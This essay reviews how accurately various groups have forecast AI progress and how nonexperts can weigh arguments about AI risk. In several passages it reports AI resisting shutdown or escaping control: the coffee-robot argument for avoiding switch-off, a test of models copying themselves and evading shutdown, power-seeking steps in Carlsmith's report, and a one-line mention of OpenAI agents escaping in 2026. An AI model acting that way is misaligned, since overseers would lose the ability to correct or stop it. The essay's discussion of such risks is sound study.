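Surveys of AI researchers include more practitioners, but their forecasts became less accurate as progress sped up. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back from 2023 at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. It judged their forecasts "just right" overall. But language models surprised most researchers in 2022 and 2023, and AI's progress in mathematics has surprised them since. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers with papers at top conferences estimated when AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

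Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament on Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and somewhat overestimated economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to comparing people by occupation. The institute began it in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Every question has a rule for deciding the outcome, and members earn more if they are right.

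The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. When the researchers compared each pair of groups on each relevant question, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Experts within each group disagreed widely, so knowing that someone works in industry is very little help in predicting how fast they expect AI to advance. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparison could have missed a difference between people training the most advanced models and the rest.

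Early reports misstated one of the panel's best-known numbers. They said that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. The question actually asked what share of panel members would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it and most would choose another would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of members to choose the rapid scenario.

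Several of the panel's other forecasts have already met reality.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey closed |
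| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% chance | September 2026 |

The programming result from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less reliable than it looks. A reader objected there that the test had only 15 problems. The new model solved five of them, and earlier models together had already solved three. The task lengths reported in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) measure how long the work would take a human expert. The panel's end-of-year forecast for these lengths was nearly out of date before the survey closed.

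Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Nonexperts who have learned that superforecasters make more cautious forecasts about AI than experts do should check whether this is still true.

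### Forecasters who already expected rapid progress

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people did. They were not typical, since most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, according to the research group Epoch AI. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

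These worried people forecast capabilities fairly well. Their median guess for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of research engineering, where 1 is the level of human experts, they guessed 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated progress on one test of software repair, guessing 88% when models reached 81%, and underestimated it on cybersecurity competitions, guessing 62% when models reached 82%. These results give nonexperts good reason to reject the idea that people alarmed about AI must overestimate what it can do.

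This does not show that alarm made anyone more accurate, because people in the group who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later. The survey also covered only one year, which is much easier to forecast than the tournament's two or three, so comparing the two sets of results can't show that the AI Digest readers are better forecasters.

Their forecasts were less accurate outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

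### Company heads and their famous predictions

The heads of AI companies see results before anyone else, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, later reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when company leaders promise something within six months, it arrives in six to eighteen.

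Some of the evidence is about revenue, so it doesn't depend on whether benchmarks are meaningful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his own forecasts. Progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one in case the change was temporary. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady, a score often takes about as long to double from 2% to 4% as it later takes to double from 10% to 20%, so early gains look deceptively small.

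Someone who consulted a different scorekeeper would reach the opposite verdict on company heads. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Three of the four misses came from company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90% of code that year, and Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth miss was Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

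Both assessments can be right, because they cover different predictions and test them differently. The Ledger scores a forecast by whether the event happened by the stated date, so one that comes true three months late counts as wrong. Todd measures how far off the date was. Studies of earlier technologies disagreed for the same reason, as many forecasts that were right about the invention counted as failures under a strict rule about timing. Extreme predictions also get more attention, so if a company head makes one wild forecast and nine sensible ones, journalists will repeat the wild one.

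Todd's method has the opposite weakness. He scored forecasts for a period when AI progress sped up, which favors anyone who usually expects fast progress. The same company heads would have done badly in a slow decade, much as the Dartmouth group did. The Ledger's five settled predictions and Todd's one unusual period are both weak evidence of lasting skill.

The Ledger's judgement on Hinton also mixes two claims. He predicted that machines would read scans better than radiologists, but the Ledger graded him on how many radiologists had jobs. Machines could outperform radiologists without changing that number, for example if cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them. Hinton deserves the black mark for advising against training radiologists, but the number of jobs doesn't measure how well machines read scans.

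### The Millennium Problems

One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, gives the sharpest test of recent forecasts. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel on other questions, gave 7%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

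Two Millennium Prize Problems were solved within three months, starting with Navier–Stokes in September. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day, and it passed.

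Events that good forecasters put at 5% should happen about one time in twenty, so this result alone would prove little. The two solutions also count as closer to one success than to two, because the same advance in AI made both possible. But the error was in the same direction as on the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the panel's programming question, and a forecast of 25% would have given this outcome five times the probability.

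In their written explanations, the panel's experts who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that people would see the result within a year or a year and a half. Experts who gave low chances tended to ignore or dismiss his claim. One instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A rival company produced a solution twenty months after Hassabis spoke. As a builder, Hassabis had inside information and a motive to boast, and he was nearly right. The institute's president, a mathematician, knew far more about the problems but had no comparable view of how fast AI was improving.

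Some of the low estimates may partly reflect an administrative rule. Several experts noted that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and inferred that a solution by 2027 could hardly count.

AI forecasting systems made the same mistake, though they are now very good at forecasting other subjects. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best systems with ten professional forecasters and found no significant difference. But Alexander says that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year, so human pride or fear of sounding foolish can't be the whole explanation. Forecasts that rely on how often similar things happened in the past will lag when a field speeds up, whether a person or an AI makes them. Alexander adds that some experts see no special problem here, and a good forecaster could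 indeed make a run of errors that share one cause.

### The theorists' records

Theorists have made fewer predictions that anyone can score. In 2008, on a blog they shared, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought one project with the right insights might improve its own software and rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower progress spread over many organisations, each building on a large stock of knowledge from others.

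Hanson was closer on the structure of the industry, since several companies have stayed close in capability and progress has needed enormous data centres. Yudkowsky can point out that the winning systems use fairly simple, general learning methods rather than large amounts of hand-built knowledge. They disagreed most about what happens once an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, which has not been tested. Neither man attached probabilities to most of what he said, so each can still claim to have won the argument.

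Yudkowsky's later exchange with Paul Christiano was more useful. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on aligning language models, so he has been both a theorist and a practitioner. In 2021 they argued about whether AI would improve smoothly or in jumps, and looked for a question they disagreed on. Christiano settled on an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1.

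AI Forecast Ledger lists this as its one success, but Yudkowsky had never said that a gold medal was likely. The system that the Ledger credits with the medal solved five of the six problems. It missed the hardest one, which Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving. Yudkowsky deserves modest credit for taking rapid progress in mathematics more seriously than Christiano, a well-informed rival, and than the superforecasters who said 2.3% a few months later. That credit does not extend to his views about what a superintelligence would want.

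Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" was the most influential model of AI timelines in the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. She then estimated when AI developers would have enough, allowing for growth in available computation and better algorithms. Her answer centred on the 2050s.

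Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of Ajeya Cotra's assumptions held up well. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year, where she had assumed 30%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew 10.7-fold each year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

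In a simplified calculation, if developers need to multiply effective computation by 10¹², they will take 12 / log₁₀(annual growth) years. That is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold growth. A researcher who put the newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model got 2030. Her original date hasn't arrived, so nobody can show that it was wrong yet, but few people who accept her method would still defend it.

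A careful nonexpert could have found the weak point in Cotra's model in 2020, because she wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part. She based her estimate of it mainly on one paper about image recognition. Yudkowsky criticised her whole approach and expected new methods to overtake it. That has not happened, though he was right that her dates were too late. Cotra later came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, so a theorist whose main forecast was poor can still predict the next year very well.

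Daniel Kokotajlo has perhaps the best forecasting record of any theorist. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he wrote a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) reviews it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then reason by writing notes to themselves, then act as agents. He also predicted the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. His forecasts about society were much weaker. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, and he says he was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views.

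Kokotajlo's second scenario, "AI 2027", erred the other way, predicting faster progress in capabilities than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, but they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes and listed their misses. Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It wrongly predicted that China would have centralised its AI companies by the middle of 2026, which fits Nardo's view that the same people are much better at forecasting technology than politics.

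Most of Kokotajlo's correct technical forecasts follow from one belief, that larger models would keep getting more capable along a fairly smooth trend. That belief was bold in 2021 and important to get right, but a listener should count the forecasts that follow from it as one success.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Nearly all the questions used to score AI forecasters are about what AI can do or how much people pay for it. A forecaster can answer both kinds correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will hurt anyone.

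Forecasters erred in both directions on the few scored questions related to harm. The AI Digest forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They had doubted that a model could meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated this kind of help. Kokotajlo, by contrast, overestimated propaganda, and most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment by now. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, and that period has not ended.

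Even the weapons question was about a model's ability. A model that could help a novice make a weapon has not yet helped anyone kill people, and whether it will depends on safeguards, who tries, and what governments do. The rule of predicting no change also did well in the tournament, partly because disasters on the tournament's list did not happen. It will keep scoring well until such a disaster happens, and that one miss may matter more than all the rule's earlier successes.

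The results since 2022 should make a listener think it more likely that machines will surpass people, and sooner, but they should barely change the listener's estimate of the chance that such machines would pursue harmful aims. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. That gap is much larger than any difference in how well such groups have predicted benchmarks.

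### Has anyone compared practitioners with theorists?

| Evidence | Groups compared | Does it separate practitioners from theorists? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala | Experts and nonexperts | No, and most dates had not arrived |
| 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | Domain experts, superforecasters, educated public | No, "domain experts" could be either |
| Researcher surveys (Asterisk, Todd) | AI researchers against outcomes | No, there was no group of theorists |
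| LEAP (Murphy and colleagues) | Computer scientists, economists, industry, policy, superforecasters, public | Partly, but by employer, and the comparison was of opinions |
| AI Digest survey (Epoch AI) | People with earlier and later dates for human-level AI | No |
| Todd | Superforecasters, public, AI experts, company heads | No, and running a company is not the same as training models |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Famous individuals | No, and only five predictions were settled |

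None of this evidence scores builders and theorists separately on the same questions, so anyone who says that one group forecasts AI better is relying on a handful of individuals. Kokotajlo did very well on technology without building anything, Hassabis was nearly right about mathematics, Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and Cotra's forecast was perhaps twenty years too slow. Well-known sceptics have been wrong too. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who, in July 2025, foresaw the recent progress in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

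LEAP could supply the missing comparison. Its members answer identical questions, and the researchers plan to compare the accuracy of the different kinds of expert as more outcomes become known. They would need to separate people who train leading models from others in industry, and find enough theorists to form a separate group. Until then, a nonexpert who wants to know what AI will be able to do in a year can start from the recent trend and then ask insiders what might break it, as advised earlier for costs. They should also add some months to any date a chief executive gives.

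## Judging an argument one cannot fully check

Nobody has a track record on whether very capable machines would pursue harmful aims, so nonexperts who want a view have to rely more on the arguments. They can't check most of the premises, but they may still learn something from how each side argues.

Goldman distinguishes two ways of judging a speaker's argument. In the first, direct argumentative justification, the listener comes to have good reasons for believing the premises, sees that they strongly support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion on that basis, so he no longer needs to trust the speaker. Novices can do this for some parts of the AI dispute. For example, they can follow the claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and can look for exceptions. But hardly anyone outside the field can judge a claim about which goals a particular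 training method produces.

In indirect argumentative justification, the listener first draws a conclusion about the speakers. Suppose that whenever Ann offers evidence, Bob produces an apparent rebuttal, but Ann never rebuts Bob's evidence. Goldman calls Bob's advantage dialectical superiority. The listener can't tell whether Bob's rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that Bob knows more about the subject. If so, his conclusion is more likely to be true. Either inference can fail, and Goldman treats the result only as an indication that Bob is right.

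Goldman is more doubtful about style. A quick, smooth reply may show that a speaker has already considered the objection, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also reply smoothly. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thought that a speaker's manner is least trustworthy where people can earn good money by seeming convincing, as expert witnesses can. The same presumably applies to people who often discuss AI on television.

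### Should novices judge the issue themselves?

The philosopher Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that even the careful version of Goldman's test fails. He argues that dialectical superiority separates people who know a subject from people who know little about it, but not a real expert from a well-prepared impostor, who will usually outshine the expert in debate. The novice lacks the knowledge needed to tell a good rebuttal from one that only sounds good. Levy considers a novice's attempt to do so a form of epistemic trespassing, and makes similar objections to Goldman's other tests.

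Levy calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to study the issue and decide for themselves, since that would take a large part of the experts' training. In his view, people use Goldman's tests to extend trust they already have, so someone who trusts a dissident website will trust the people it recommends, just as someone who trusts universities will trust a professor. Levy therefore wants to change the surroundings in which people choose whom to trust. Societies once developed ways to vouch for the quality of goods when buyers no longer knew the sellers, and he thinks we need something similar to make reliable news sources and real experts easier to recognise.

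This proposal, like Anderson's procedure, suits climate science better than AI, because no institution could now direct citizens to people known to be right about superintelligence.

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the opposite advice, recommending that readers compare and assess the two sides' arguments for themselves. They think the quality of the arguments is mostly evident, and that explanations of why experts disagree should be an afterthought. But Hinton and LeCun still disagree, which suggests that the better argument is not so easy to recognise.

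Levy mentions in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the listener can start from whatever both sides accept. A novice can therefore find the premise on which the two sides disagree, check whether each has replied to the other's point about it, and follow the exchange for several rounds. A speaker can nearly always give one reply, but it is harder to keep giving relevant replies when an informed opponent objects each time.

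Real novices may not be this disciplined. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) write in *Non experts* that Goldman's followers have mostly assumed listeners are competent and unbiased. The paper draws on work by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who finds that people do consider arguments, past performance and majority opinion much as Goldman recommends. But people also check whether a message fits what they already believe, and accept it more readily if it does.

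### A checklist for written arguments

A novice can at least check whether an author has made the argument easy for others to test. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy called this quality "reasoning transparency" in a 2017 guide for researchers. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs:

- Does the author state the premises, so that a reader could reject one and see what happens to the conclusion?
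- Does the author give sources for the factual claims, and admit where a claim is only a judgement?
- Does the author say how confident they are, preferably with a number?
- Does the author say what evidence would change their mind?
- Does the author answer the best case against the conclusion, in a form its supporters would accept?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good theorist's argument to test. He splits the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts with great skill (65%), and people have strong incentives to build it (80%). Making such systems safe proves much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%). Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do enormous damage (65%),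 this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control (40%), and the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). Then

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

On the other side, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019) that intelligence does not in itself bring a wish to dominate. They say that people have that wish because of how their ancestors evolved, and that machines have no such history.

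| Question | Carlsmith | Zador and LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Premises stated? | Yes, in six numbered steps | Yes, and easy to find |
| Sources given? | Many, but the probabilities are his own judgement | Mostly general points about evolution |
| Confidence stated? | A number for each step and for the total | A flat statement that AI would not want to take over |
| What would change their minds? | Mostly implicit, though readers can see which step a new result affects | Not stated |
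| Best opposing case answered? | He discusses how people might notice and correct failures, and published critics' reviews | Not in the essay, though LeCun replied to it afterwards |

Carlsmith does better on most lines, as expected when a long report is compared with a short magazine essay, but that doesn't make him right. Nobody can check his 40% for the third step, which has a large effect on the total, but a reader who thinks it should be 20% can see that the total falls by half. The critics who reviewed the report also gave their own numbers, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to above 70%. The report's transparency showed readers where the critics disagreed but didn't bring the critics closer to agreement.

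The last line is the most revealing for Zador and LeCun. Their premise is probably true, since nobody has bred machines to compete for mates or territory. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an evolved instinct. In an online discussion of the essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that designers would build safeguards into the machine's objectives, and that only very foolish people would leave them out.

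Each man had responded to the other, so a novice who read the exchange couldn't credit either with dialectical superiority. But he would have learned that they disagreed about whether designers can reliably build the safeguards they intend into a very capable machine. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that companies grow these systems without understanding their inner workings. This is a better point than any about instincts, and a sceptic needs to answer it. One possible answer, which the moderator put to Soares at a public event in 2026, is that language models learn from human writing, so they may interpret human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

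### Does the checklist favour theorists?

The checklist favors theorists to some extent, because they write arguments for a living, whereas a practitioner may know things that she can't put into words. The neonatal nurses who sensed infections early, for example, would at first have failed every line of the checklist. Some practitioners also can't publish what they know, because their employers keep it secret.

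The nurses earned trust differently, because blood tests later confirmed their hunches. If an engineer has a strong feeling about how the next model will behave but can't explain it, a listener can ask her to write down a forecast, then check it himself in a few months. For claims about current systems, this kind of evidence is better than a well-organised essay.

Tacit knowledge is a weaker excuse for not giving an argument when the claim is about superintelligence, because such knowledge comes from practice and nobody has worked with a superintelligent machine. A practitioner who is sure that such machines would be harmless has either an argument, which she could write down, or a feeling she formed while working with weaker systems.

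Theorists can also gain too much credibility from writing well. A long report with numbered steps looks rigorous even when its key numbers are guesses. Cotra's biological anchors model was very transparent, but the dates it forecast were probably far too late. Her openness still helped readers find the weak point.

### How well do lay people judge arguments?

Clear writing may mislead readers about how much they have understood. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues gave lay people either popular articles on scientific claims or articles written for experts. Those who read the popular articles agreed more with the claims and felt more confident in their judgement of them. A popular book about superintelligence and a short essay mocking the idea probably both have this effect.

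Listeners also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that mock jurors believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. But once jurors learned that a witness had been wrong about a detail, they found a witness who had been unsure of that detail more credible than one who had been sure of it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found a similar penalty for confident advisers who proved inaccurate. But when people couldn't see how accurate the advisers had been, or had to pay to find out, they followed the confident ones whether or not they were right. They were also less interested in buying the records of the more confident advisers. This is worrying for the AI dispute, where records are hard to find and often irrelevant to the question at issue.

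Other experiments test more directly whether people can judge a debate on a question they can't check. Researchers run them because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, perhaps by watching two systems argue. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

In the first experiments, by Parrish and colleagues (2022), short debates did not make judges more accurate, but later results were more encouraging. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between AI models, compared with 60% without help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)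 notes in summarising this work that many errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

In both of these later experiments, debaters could show the judge real quotations from the story. No such text exists for superintelligence, so experiments in which the debaters have no hidden source are a closer match. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of an AI model debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each speaking three times in at most 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but was about 50% after advice from a single adviser.

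The improvement was statistically significant, but judges would average 50% by guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom chose correctly after the debate. A group that size would do at least that well by guessing about one time in eleven. So the debate mostly corrected people's earlier mistakes and may have left them little better than chance.

Two further results are more hopeful. Pooling the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%, although group discussion added nothing. Carro and colleagues also found that judges had some sense of when they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all answers were correct after the debate, compared with 75.0% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A listener who feels fairly sure after hearing both sides probably has some reason to, but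 is likely to be wrong more often than he expects.

People did better on a more familiar subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Debates between AI models that could cite reference sources raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

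Although the average change was small, a single adviser could affect people strongly. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. By the end, judges still gave the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions. Rahman and colleagues also measured the judges' confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Those who heard only one side would have done better to ignore how certain they felt and always say 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

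Hearing both sides does not always help, however. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, people consulted an AI model that they knew was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers first made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the other, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were incorrect. A novice reading about AI risk could easily become more confident in a false claim in the same way, particularly if he starts with someone he already believes.

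### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measures how people's views changed after they heard the case for AI risk. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Eighty-nine people completed a survey both before and after the event.

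The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but answers came in broad bands and this was a move of only one. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents who had previously heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Their confidence also rose more than any other group's. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

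Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and people who come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a typical audience. More basically, the survey measured whether people's estimates changed, but not whether they became more accurate. The likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 that Kestin and Soares report is not evidence about AI, because it compares the hypothesis that the event tended to raise people's estimates with the hypothesis that rises and falls were equally likely.

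The newcomers' confidence may have risen because they learned something true that the others already knew, or because they heard a fluent speaker on a subject where they had no objections ready. A better experiment would send half of a random audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear a sceptic of similar skill, then have the speakers swap rooms. If newcomers agreed with whoever spoke last, their reaction to one evening would be weak evidence that an argument is sound.

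### Eight weeks of argument

Four months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to bring experts and superforecasters together, although they had much more time and knowledge than a typical nonexpert. Some readers suggested that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the organisers tested this idea in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 22 people.

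Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI. They were mostly safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through similar contacts. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might transform this century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when the online discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

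The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

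The two groups probably didn't disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The concerned participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that theoretical arguments need real examples. The sceptics could explain the opposing arguments that technical progress had been faster than expected and that companies have incentives to be careless. These sceptics had counterarguments, so Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that many scientists dismiss the danger without much counterargument doesn't apply to them, though it may be true of some famous scientists.

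The groups also disagreed little about capabilities. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. They differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

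The participants also searched for cruxes, questions about the next few years whose answers were expected to change the groups' estimates the most, either narrowing the gap between them or widening it. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them, and studied four at length. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

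The gap would narrow so little partly because of arithmetic. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might make later, weighted by their probability. A sceptic at 0.12% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 1.2% chance that new evidence will raise her forecast to 10%, because 1.2% of 10% is 0.12%. People who start this far apart must each expect to stay roughly where they are, though a surprise could still move one of them a long way.

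The two groups mostly cared about different evidence. Results in research on controlling AI mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI seeking power in harmful ways. Faster progress on most capabilities would have changed few minds.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 resembles the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but it is much weaker evidence if LeCun is right that the agents were only following instructions. It would be worth asking the same 22 people whether the escape changed their estimates.

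### When both sides understand and still disagree

The final medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 167. At least one of them must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, whatever probability the evidence supports, since 13 × 13 is about 169. Yet both groups had spent weeks on the subject and could state each other's case. A novice who spends an afternoon reading the same arguments has no good reason to think he will weigh them more accurately.

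This doesn't show that the arguments on both sides are equally good. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be slow to change their minds even when they hear a good reason to. Researchers who have worked on joint projects with their scientific opponents seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. One side in the AI dispute may have had the better argument, but a listener can't identify it by watching who changes their mind.

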